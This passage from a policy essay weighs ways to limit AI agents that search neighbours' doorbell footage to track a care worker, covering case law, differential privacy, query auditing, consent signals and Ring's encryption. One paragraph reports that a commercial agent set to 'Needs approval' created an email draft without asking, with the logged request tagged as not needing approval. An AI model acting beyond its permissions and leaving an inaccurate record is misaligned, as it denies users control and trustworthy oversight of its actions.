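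Any particular number is harder to justify. Fairbanks found that courts drew the line for phone-location records in different places after *Carpenter*. Massachusetts' highest court required a warrant for more than six hours of records, an appeals court in South Carolina treated five days as a search, and a trial court in the Bronx decided that two days was not a search. The Massachusetts judges wanted a clear line but barely explained why it should fall at six hours. Kerr had predicted such problems, and the Supreme Court cited similar ones in *Chatrie* when it refused to set a time threshold.

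Hours are an especially poor measure for doorbells, since a single departure time can reveal the gap in the care worker's morning. A limit could count sensitive facts instead. Ogundoyin and Ikram did so in 970 test runs of up to 20 turns each, recording when each run first disclosed a protected fact. Of 311 such disclosures, 188 came in the second and third turns. Each later turn added little, as they conclude, but the last ten together produced 69 disclosures, or 22% of the total. A limit would therefore have to take effect within the first few requests and stay in force.

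Repeated questions about the same fact should count too. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems that blur private numbers before answering. When a system blurred each answer separately, an observer could reduce the average error from 2.8% to 0.6% by combining the answers. When it blurred the underlying values once and reused the blurred values, the error stayed at about 2.9%.

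The Massachusetts court counted the data that the police received, regardless of how much prosecutors used at trial. That approach would suit agents well. An agent that downloads a week of clips to find out whether the care worker came on Wednesday has received the whole week, even if it tells its user only "yes". A limit that counted only the answers would leave out most of the data the agent now holds.

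The next decision is whether each household gets its own allowance or all of them share one. Suppose the limit is five of the care worker's visits a week. With separate allowances, the six households can learn about 30 of her 40 visits by pooling their records. With a shared allowance, the household at number 9 will use it up by Tuesday lunchtime just by logging her three daily visits there, and the other households won't be able to find out why she is late.

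Exempting what a household records at its own front door would fix the second problem. The household at number 9 could then log its own carer freely. The exemption would have to cover only one door, because exempting every camera a person owns would let a landlord with cameras at a dozen buildings follow a tenant between them.

Resetting the total creates another loophole. If the total returns to zero every Monday but the agent keeps its old answers, a limit of five visits a week lets it collect answers from 260 visits in a year. A reset makes sense only for information the agent has deleted, along with any copies and anything it inferred from that information.

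Finally, several agents may serve the same household, and several households may cooperate. To keep each agent from starting its own count at zero, somebody would have to keep a shared ledger of what every agent had learned about the care worker. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, call this a paradox of traceability, because the logs used to hold an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. The software keeping the ledger would also have to identify everyone who walked past, including people nobody had asked about. If it mistook a colleague for the care worker, it would add the colleague's visits to her total.

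### Restricting the archive

The law professors Gray and Citron defend a right to "quantitative privacy", meaning that people can reasonably expect large quantities of information about them to stay private even when no single piece is private. But they want courts to enforce it by judging the surveillance technology, not by measuring what each investigation reveals. Courts would consider three main factors: how much the technology can observe, how easily it can expand, and how much it costs.

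One proposal would apply the Fourth Amendment to every use of a technology that could support broad and indiscriminate surveillance, including uses that revealed very little. A court would settle each technology's status once, whereas under the mosaic theory it has to assess a new collection of facts in every case. The proposal came three years after *Maynard* and thirteen years before *Chatrie*, where the Supreme Court also declined to exempt a request from scrutiny because it was small.

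A 1989 Supreme Court case supports their focus on the archive. Journalists had asked the FBI for summaries of people's criminal records, which the FBI had compiled entirely from public sources. The Court held that the summaries were exempt from disclosure because there was "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and one computerised file. Similarly, each household may know its own part of the care worker's visits, but that doesn't entitle anyone to search all six parts together.

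Gray and Citron wrote about the government, so applying their test to neighbours is an analogy. Six linked doorbells are cheap and easy to add to, but they cover only one street, which a judge might not consider broad. Gray and Citron accept that some technologies will be close cases. For households, it would be safer to treat records from any two front doors as a combined archive, since two were enough to reveal the probable clinic visit.

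They would exempt human observers, even an officer who compiled a detailed record by traditional methods, because people can't watch everybody all the time. Slobogin would regulate lengthy human surveillance as well. The exemption makes more sense for households than for a police force with many officers, because few neighbours would visit six homes every morning to ask about the care worker.

The main objection is that an archive rule blocks useful searches. A parent whose child did not come home from school would want to search every nearby doorbell camera at once. One reply is that this search doesn't require a combined archive. Each household's agent could check its own log for a child in a red coat and report only a match. Gray and Citron favour leaving data in separate databases with controls on searches between them, because this limits the scope of surveillance and the opportunities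 for abuse.

But the man at number 31 could use the same method with a picture of the care worker. To stop him, the archive rule would have to cover any search of several households' logs, wherever they are stored. The search for the child would then need permission again.

A graded limit would preserve many useful searches. *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (Brazeal, 2020) proposes that police should need reasonable suspicion for less intrusive digital searches and a warrant based on probable cause for more intrusive ones. A household version might require a stated reason to check one departure time and outside approval to reconstruct a person's week. However, somebody would again have to judge how much each search reveals.

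Brazeal also wants courts to review some surveillance programmes as a whole. A camera company could do something similar by looking for patterns across its customers' searches. Thirty requests about one woman would stand out, but only if the company could tell they were all about the same person.

Gray and Citron argue that access rules cannot justify every kind of data collection. They accept that New York's Domain Awareness System, which drew on 3,000 public and private cameras, had to run constantly to be useful for reconstructing past events. For systems like it, they suggest negotiated limits on collection, access and retention, subject to court review. But they say no access rule could justify the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, because hardly any of the data was relevant to terrorism. By the same reasoning, if the households have no good reason to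 pool a year of visits, limiting who may search the record would not justify pooling them.

### Matching the purpose to the setting

Suppose the client at number 31 is still waiting at noon for a visit due at 11:10, and he asks when the care worker left number 22. A curious neighbour could ask the same question and get the same answer. Only a setting rule would treat the two requests differently, because it depends on why each person is asking.

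*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces this long-standing idea in computing to "Hippocratic" databases, which label data with its permitted purposes when it is collected and check later queries against the labels. A doorbell log could be labeled for receiving visitors and protecting the home. The man's question about his own visitors would fit that label, but a question about the care worker's week would not.

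Newer proposals use Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to check what an agent plans to disclose. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), an agent describes each planned flow of information in the theory's terms, simulates what the recipient could infer, and checks the flow against social norms before it acts. The design deals with a user's messages, calendar and notes, but the simulation would be useful for doorbells too. Number 22's agent could simulate what a departure time would reveal to number 31. It would miss the clinic, though, unless it also had the time the care worker reached number 31.

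The stated purpose must be narrow, or the rule will permit almost anything. KC and colleagues give the example of a cancer survivor who is legally entitled not to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot helps her with an insurance form, drafting answers that mention regular hospital visits and a health-related career break. The insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Using the saved conversation counts as "personalised assistance", so the chatbot has kept to its declared purpose. KC and colleagues would require the system to record the setting in which she shared the information and restrict use of that information in other settings.

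A suitable purpose also justifies revealing only the facts it requires. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests cooperative agents on tasks that require them to share some information and withhold the rest, and attributes leaks to answers that include more than the setting warrants. The waiting client needs to know whether the care worker has left number 22, but not how long she spent there or whom she talked to on the doorstep.

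It is less clear who should decide the norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes two methods researchers have used, translating legislation into formal logic and surveying people about short scenarios. Legislation rarely covers whether one client may ask another about a shared carer. A survey's results would depend on whether the researchers asked people who own doorbell cameras or people who encounter a dozen of them a day. Even a fair sample would only show what most people accept, and the care worker might belong to the minority harmed by those norms.

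There may be no settled norms to find. Jenkins and colleagues report on a workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. Some thought contextual integrity was still sound but needed to be applied in a new way. Others wanted to discard it, because agents operate in situations where people have not yet worked out which information flows are appropriate.

Norms could also change in the wrong direction. The Supreme Court suggested in a 2001 case about heat sensors that a technology might lose its legal restrictions once the public commonly used it. Gray and Citron reject that reasoning because it would let technology determine how much privacy people have. A setting rule based on surveys would have the same weakness, because the survey answers would shift as households got used to swapping logs.

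People can also lie about their purposes, and the curious neighbour may say that his carer is late. Norfolk's police system prompted officers for a reason and accepted "la la la la". An agent might check the claim against its user's calendar, but someone who expects a carer every day would always have a plausible excuse.

Even honest requests can add up. If the client asks where she is every time she is late, each request fits the setting, but after a year he has a detailed record of her punctuality. A setting rule would need some limit on accumulation to prevent this. A cumulative limit alone, however, would allow the neighbour's first request no matter how bad his reason was. *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that sending accurate data to the wrong recipient or for the wrong purpose can violate privacy even when a mathematical measure of leakage shows no leakage.

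David Sklansky, a law professor, makes a broader criticism that applies to all of these rules. He argues that courts and scholars have focused too much on information, when privacy is about much more than controlling where information goes (Stanford Law School, *David Sklansky*). A care worker who lowers her voice on every doorstep has lost something even if no agent ever searches for her. Limiting searches would not restore it while she could not tell when the microphones were on.

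### Do questions about places deserve more freedom?

The parking question passes every test because whether a space is occupied doesn't depend on whose car is in it. An agent can answer from one live picture without recognising anyone, comparing cameras or keeping a record. It would be reasonable to let agents answer such questions freely. Most of what people want to know about a street is of this kind, such as whether the bins are out or the pavement is icy.

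But a question's wording doesn't reliably show whether it is about a place or a person. "Who was outside the clinic at 11:30?" specifies a place and asks who was there, as the police did in *Chatrie*. "Is the space outside number 22 free?" names nobody, but if only one household parks there, the answer shows whether its car is out. An agent that checked every five minutes would ask 288 times a day and could time each departure to within about five minutes.

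Some answers about places can endanger someone without identifying anyone. The answer to "Is there a visitor at number 9?" doesn't reveal which carer is inside, but a burglar could infer from a "no" that the client is probably alone. Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a pet-care assistant's delivery schedule reveals when a home is empty.

More freedom is therefore justified when many people use the place, the answer is about the present, and the agent neither identifies anyone nor keeps the result. A home doesn't meet the first condition, and neither does somebody else's parking space, although the man at number 31 can ask about his own space without a limit.

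Naming a person makes a request more worrying when no one checks the reason for it. Gray and Citron are more comfortable with police surveillance of a particular suspect than with general surveillance of everyone. For police, choosing a target can be a safeguard, because an officer must show a judge why that person may be involved in a crime. A neighbour who chooses the care worker has no such evidence and doesn't need a judge's approval.

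### Emergencies

Any of the rules could include an exception for searches for missing children. The setting rule hardly needs one, since almost everybody would accept using doorbell footage this way. A cumulative limit needs one most, because such a search has to build the record of movements that the limit is meant to prevent.

Gray and Citron note that even if police needed a warrant to use drones, they could still use them without prior approval in an emergency. They also argue that the seriousness of a crime should affect whether a search is reasonable, but not whether it counts as a search. By the same reasoning, an agent's urgent search would still be restricted. The agent could run it at once but would have to record who asked and why, and someone independent would review the search afterwards.

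An emergency exception, such as one for finding a missing child, does not require a permanent archive. Officials defended collecting phone records partly by saying they needed speed in a crisis. Gray and Citron reply that most of the successes the officials cited began with evidence from ordinary investigations, so narrower searches would have worked as well. A search for a child also begins with evidence: a description, a place and a time. The agents could look only at footage recorded after the last confirmed sighting, stop when someone finds the child, and delete the copies.

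A violent former partner can also report a woman missing, and police can justify a very large search by concern for a woman's safety, as they did in Texas after a suspected abortion. For adults, it would be safest to send any match to the emergency services instead of the person who asked. The emergency services could then tell a worried relative that the woman was safe without saying where she was. This would be slower than answering the relative directly, and it would protect the woman only if she had nothing to fear from the police.

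### Can bystanders consent?

Asking the care worker for permission seems fairer than guessing what she would accept. *AI Snitches*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, makes consent a central demand for AI agents. The group wants any participant in a private conversation to be able to shut agents out, and wants agents to get everyone's agreement before they send chat data to a company's servers. Agents would also have to declare their presence, and anyone affected could find out what data the agents were using and why.

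These demands suit a group chat, where the software has a list of participants. On a street, a doorbell would have to identify passers-by before it could check whether they had agreed, so it would have to recognise even those who wanted to avoid recognition. A universal veto would also go too far, because any passer-by, including a burglar, could prevent a household from recording its own front step.

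Consent also means little if the care worker thinks she would lose the work if she refused. Jenkins and colleagues add that people click through consent requests out of habit, as they do with cookie banners, and that withdrawing consent may have no effect on agents that have already received the data. They leave open whose consent should count when an agent affects people who have never dealt with it.

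A more workable principle is to keep a restriction in place unless the person it protects explicitly agrees to lift it. By default, agents would not track the care worker between houses. She could let waiting clients see which visit she was on, for that day only, and switch this off without giving a reason.

Even then, her permission would not be enough for her whole route, because it would also reveal how much care the client at number 9 needs. That client would have to agree too.

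## Can software enforce these limits?

Software can reliably check whether a token covers a camera or whether an agent has made five requests today. It is much less reliable at working out why someone is asking, or which of several women in navy tunics a picture shows. Most existing controls avoid those judgements by asking the user for permission.

### What permission systems check

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 designs from 2024 to 2026 that let users set their own limits on an agent. They found three recurring aims: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same result every time because no AI model makes the decision. Each aim featured in about half the designs, but no design fully achieved all three. Nobody had mathematically verified that the enforcement worked, and only six designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

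The five commercial agents tested in May and June 2026 were mostly better at letting users change their minds, but their enforcement was harder to follow. When set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the logged request was tagged as not requiring approval. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it works through, and it opened Gmail freely. Companies change these products often, so the details may already be out of date.

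Software that enforced permissions perfectly would still enforce bad decisions about what to allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested how well people make such decisions. They recruited 205 people in the United States and used the answers of 203. Participants trained an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about which data it could share to complete a task. They could answer always, yes this time, no this time or never. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning to watch for this.

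The researchers counted a choice as appropriate if the participant shared what the task needed and withheld the rest. No participant chose appropriately for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. Nine in ten shared too much in at least 15.4% of requests. Participants shared about 78% of the items they wrongly believed the task needed, and more than a third of the items they correctly recognised as unnecessary.

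People also withheld too much, refusing to give their social security number in 46.3% of the cases where the task required it. Some of these refusals were probably deliberate, since a person may prefer losing a service to sharing the number.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict each person's choices, so that an agent could ask less often. Its predictions matched the user's choices 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% when it had none of that person's earlier decisions. This measures only agreement with the user, so if the man at number 31 always allows searches for the care worker, a good predictor will learn to allow them too.

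The participants were deciding about their own data, or occasionally their family's. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, and a parent can reasonably make that decision for a child. The household at number 22 has no such authority over the care worker. It also benefits from swapping logs with the neighbours, while she bears the risk. Ring's permission check covers the app, the camera and the operation, so it doesn't take her wishes into account.

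Most of the 21 designs in Michael and Roesner's review protect a user from an agent that makes mistakes or follows instructions hidden in a web page. On the care worker's street, the threat is the user, and the agent does what that user wants. Only one of the designs deals with malicious users in a system shared by several people or agents.

### Signals that refuse an agent

If the household can't speak for her, perhaps the care worker could signal her own refusal. Fight for the Future proposes several standard signals. "Human Only Mode" would shut every agent out of a device with one click and keep agents from reviewing that session afterwards. A "Dev Ban Signal" would let an app's developer block agents, and users could not override it. A camera company could use it to keep agents away from stored footage whatever the household preferred, but the household's agent could then no longer check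 the recordings for a parcel.

A signal from the care worker herself is harder to design. Her phone could broadcast a request not to track her, but a doorbell would have to work out which person in the picture was carrying the phone. If the phone sent the same code at every door, that code would identify her far better than her tunic does. A code that changed from door to door would avoid this if every agent obeyed the request.

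Agents might ignore it. In January, OpenAI (2026) published proposals from a privacy hackathon in Dublin, without endorsing them. One group concluded that existing consent systems fail mainly at enforcing people's preferences, not at expressing them. The organisers pointed to the limits of earlier efforts such as Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track people across the web and that most websites ignored.

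The group proposed letting the user's own agent store and enforce the preferences. Another team's design, MindGuard, would run on the user's device, deny requests by default, and either block them or return made-up data. This could work when the agent belongs to the person it protects. The care worker's agent could withhold her calendar, but it has no control over the doorbell at number 22. Made-up data would also be worse than a refusal for a client trying to find out whether his carer has had an accident.

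The law can make companies obey a signal. California requires businesses to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that opts people out of the sale of their data. In 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle several claims, including that it had ignored the signal. A similar rule could cover camera companies and agent makers, but probably not a neighbour who wrote his own software.

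### Adding noise to the answers

Instead of asking who agreed to a search, software can blur the result. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise so that one person's data barely changes the probability of any answer. Let D be a set of records that includes the care worker and D′ the same set without her. A method M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set of possible answers S:

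P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Someone who thought it equally likely that she was or wasn't in the records could be at most 52.5% sure either way after seeing one answer.

For a count of people, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 people at ε = 0.1. If 400 people used the pavement today, an agent might receive a count of 391 or 412, which is accurate enough to tell whether the street is busy.

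The protection weakens with every answer. Two separately blurred answers can each shift the odds by a factor of e^ε, so together they can shift them by e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). In other words, the losses add up. Suppose 30 agents query a pooled archive and each gets one answer a day for a week, at a loss of 0.1 per answer:

30 × 7 × 0.1 = 21

This simple bound assumes that all 210 answers point as strongly as possible to the same conclusion. Because the noise is random, some of them will point the other way. In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a tighter bound for k answers, which allows a small probability δ that the guarantee fails:

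ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 210 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two parts come to about 7.6 and 2.2, for a total of 9.8.

Both bounds are weak. A loss of 21 lets the odds shift by a factor of about 1.3 billion, and a loss of 9.8 by about 18,000. Even under the tighter bound, someone who thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the care worker attended the clinic could become about 95% sure that she did.

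A real snoop would usually learn less than these limits allow. Suppose each of the 210 answers is a count that would be one higher if she attended the clinic, and the snoop knows everything else about the data. If he starts from even odds and the answers carry the usual noise, he would guess correctly whether she attended about 52% of the time after one answer and about 76% of the time after all 210.

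Adding more noise would reduce the loss but make the answers useless. To keep the week's total loss to 1 under the tighter bound, the average error would have to rise to about 80 people, on a street that only a few hundred people use. A better option is to add noise to each day's count once and give all 30 agents the same number. The week's total loss would then be 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, because repeating an answer reveals nothing new. Google did something similar in 2020 with its Covid-19 mobility reports, which published noisy figures on how visits to places such as parks and shops had changed in each region.

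None of this helps with a question about one named person. The answer to "Was the care worker at the clinic on Wednesday?" is yes or no, and at ε = 0.1 software could give the true answer at most 52.5% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need an ε of at least ln 19, or about 2.9, for that answer alone. Software can hide any one person's contribution to a count and still show how busy the pavement is, but the answer about the care worker depends entirely on her contribution.

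The designer also has to decide what counts as one person's data. If the noise limits the loss to 0.1 per visit, the limit for the care worker's 40 visits a week is 4, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 55. Keeping the limit at 0.1 for all 40 visits together would take 40 times as much noise.

Differential privacy has an administrative advantage. Every answer draws on the same privacy budget for everybody, so the software only has to count the answers it gives and doesn't need to record whom anyone looked up.

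### Refusing the revealing question

A system can also give exact answers but refuse questions whose answers would reveal too much. Query auditing does this by checking each new question against the answers already given.

Suppose agents are allowed to find out how many care visits the street gets in a day, but not how many any one client gets. The man at number 31 asks for the total at all six houses and is told it is 8. Then he asks for the total without number 9. The answer, 5, would reveal that number 9 gets 3 visits, so the auditor should refuse the second question.

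But a refusal can give away the answer. If number 22's agent says when the care worker left on every day except Wednesday, the man will wonder what happened on Wednesday. In a less obvious case, he asks for the most minutes of care that any client at numbers 4, 9 and 14 receives in a day, and the answer is 105. He then asks the same about numbers 4 and 14 only. If the answer were 105 again, the auditor could give it, because the man still wouldn't know which of the two clients received that much care. The true answer is 30, which would prove that the 105 minutes belong to number 9. The auditor therefore refuses, but because the man understands the rule, he can infer from the refusal that the 105 minutes belong to number 9.

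In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed that an auditor should decide whether to answer a question based on the question and the earlier answers, without looking at the true answer. The man could then predict every refusal, so he would learn nothing from one. This makes the system less useful, because the auditor has to refuse whenever any possible answer would reveal the protected fact.

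Auditing also misses whatever the questioner learned elsewhere. An auditor at number 22 would see one harmless question about a departure time, but would not know that number 31's own doorbell had filmed the care worker's arrival.

David Brewer and Michael Nash's 1989 "Chinese wall" model, designed for financial consultants, takes some of this outside knowledge into account. A consultant may start with any bank's files, but after that she may not open a competing bank's. She may still open an oil company's files, because the two don't compete. Another rule limits what she may write, because she could otherwise copy the first bank's figures into the oil company's file, where a colleague who advises a rival bank could read them.

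On the care worker's street, software could treat the six doorbell logs as if they belonged to competitors. Number 31's agent already uses its own household's log, so it could not open number 22's, and the man would never see the two times that point to the clinic. The writing rule would also stop the agent from copying its log into a memory that the other households' agents read. Software could enforce these limits by tracking only which logs each agent had opened, without recognising anyone in the pictures.

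Because the wall is so simple, it would block the client who wants to know why his carer is late, yet still let the household at number 9 study her three daily visits there for as long as it liked. A consulting firm also knows who its consultants are, whereas the man could open number 22's log with another agent under a second account. The wall would stop him only if both agents shared one access history.

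### The record of who looked up whom

To enforce a cumulative limit on searches for one person, agents need a shared record of what each has already learned about that person; a history of opened logs is not enough. For example, six agents would need such a record if together they were allowed to learn about no more than five of the care worker's visits a week.

Such a record would be sensitive even without any footage. It could show that a man looks up his former wife every evening, or that three households have been checking on the same teenager. If it listed the visits that agents had disclosed, to avoid counting one twice, it would contain part of the timetable that the limit is meant to protect.

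People could learn from the record without opening it. If the man's first question of the week is refused because the limit has been reached, he knows that other people have been looking for her. He could also use up the allowance on purpose, and then the client at number 14 would get no answer when she failed to arrive.

Agents could store codes in place of names and faces. A hash function turns data into a code that is hard to reverse, but the smallest change in the data produces a completely different code. Two pictures of the same woman are never identical, so their codes would differ unless the agents first agreed on who she was and made the code from that identity. Codes made from names or phone numbers would match, but anyone able to compute them could do so for each of the few hundred people who use the street until one matched. A secret key would prevent outsiders from doing this,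 but not the company that held the key.

Cryptography can also hide the agents' counts from one another. In secure multiparty computation, several computers compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, so the six agents could learn only whether their combined total had reached five. But each agent would still have to recognise her correctly and report its count honestly, and the man could still learn from a refusal that others had been asking.

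A company could instead keep the record in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a server that runs only approved software and that the company's own staff can't browse. This is more practical than having six households' agents compute together, but everyone would have to trust the company's software and the hardware maker. The company would also have to keep the entries for as long as the agents kept their old answers, which could be years.

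The remaining remedy is to limit each household's total searches rather than the number of searches for each person. Each household could get five search tokens a week and spend one on every search, no matter whom it is for. A technique called a blind signature lets the issuer confirm that a token is genuine without knowing which household received it, so nobody has to keep a list of who searched for whom. Six households could still spend all 30 of their tokens on the care worker, but tokens would at least stop one agent from sending 30 requests about her in a few seconds.

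Tokens are the only one of these remedies that avoids having to recognise her, but they give up the limit that would protect her in particular. A single company that ran all six agents could more easily enforce a real cumulative limit, because every request would already pass through its servers. But the company would then hold the sensitive record itself, and its count would miss requests from any household that used a different company's agent.

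### Leaving less to search

This accounting would not matter much if the agents had little to search, and the simplest way to achieve that is to delete recordings sooner. Ring lets owners keep video for one to 180 days, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*, but a new setting doesn't apply to footage already stored. The six doorbells would hold about 1,000 of the care worker's visits if their owners kept video for 180 days, compared with eight if they kept it for one day.

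Recordings kept for only a day could still reveal the gap on a single Wednesday, since that takes only two times from the same morning. Short retention would make it harder to discover that she goes every week, as long as the agents also deleted their descriptions and conclusions. The drawback is that a household returning from a two-week holiday to a broken window would find the recording gone.

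Local processing keeps video out of a company's archive. Some cameras store recordings at home, and a computer in the house could examine them and tell the agent only that a parcel had arrived. Fight for the Future wants agents to work this way by default and to use private cloud processing only when local processing isn't possible. Owners would have to buy and maintain more equipment and probably accept a weaker AI model, and they could lose their recordings if a burglar took the recorder.

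Keeping footage at home hides it from the camera company, but it doesn't restrict what an agent tells the neighbours. Each household's agent could still check its own recordings, so searches across homes could continue, both for lost dogs and for the care worker.

Ring's new default encryption, which it began rolling out in September, leaves video in the cloud but limits how long the company can read it. According to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), the encryption keys change every five minutes. Ring keeps its copy of the keys in a secure enclave, which releases them to the company's services for the features an owner has switched on. Ring destroys its copy after 24 hours. If the owner wants Ring to process an older clip, the owner's app has to send the key, and Ring discards it afterwards.

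Owners can also choose end-to-end encryption, under which Ring never receives the keys. They can still watch live video and play recordings, but they lose many of the features that make a camera useful to an agent: video search, written descriptions, sharing with a flatmate's account, and alerts that rely on Ring's servers.

Privacy groups disagree about how much the new default achieves. Fight for the Future, in *Ring = ICE*, calls it "a big security improvement" but wants end-to-end encryption to be the default, because police, hackers and Ring's staff might still access the most recent day's video. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for EFF in *Cold TAKE*, say it might add no more than "a speed bump".

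Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reports that, for customers with either kind of encryption, Ring says it can give police only the encrypted files and information such as subscriber details. This claim is believable for footage more than a day old, because Ring no longer has the keys. For the most recent day, whether it holds depends on Ring's access controls, since its services can still decrypt the video.

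The care worker gains less than the owner, because the household's phones keep their keys. An agent on one of those phones could still read clips for as long as Ring stored them, which can be up to 180 days, and any descriptions it saved elsewhere could last longer. Ring also stores the encrypted files with metadata such as timestamps, which could show when each of the six cameras was recording.

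Under Ring's new default, a person given shared access to a camera can't view anything recorded before the owner added them. The same rule would be useful for agents. A neighbour who connected an agent on Friday could not use it to search for what happened on Wednesday. He could not investigate a theft that he noticed too late, but he would still have live video and everything recorded from Friday on.

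Google went further with Location History, the service at issue in *Chatrie*. In December 2023, it announced that it would move the data from its servers to users' phones, so police can no longer ask it to search everyone's movements at once. Users lost the web version of their timeline, and anyone who loses a phone without an encrypted backup also loses the history. In 2025, a technical fault deleted some people's timelines, and only those with backups had a chance of recovering them.

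Location History recorded the movements of the phone's owner, so moving it to the phone gave that person control over it. The same change would move doorbell footage of the care worker to the phone of the household at number 22, who could still send it to anyone on the street.
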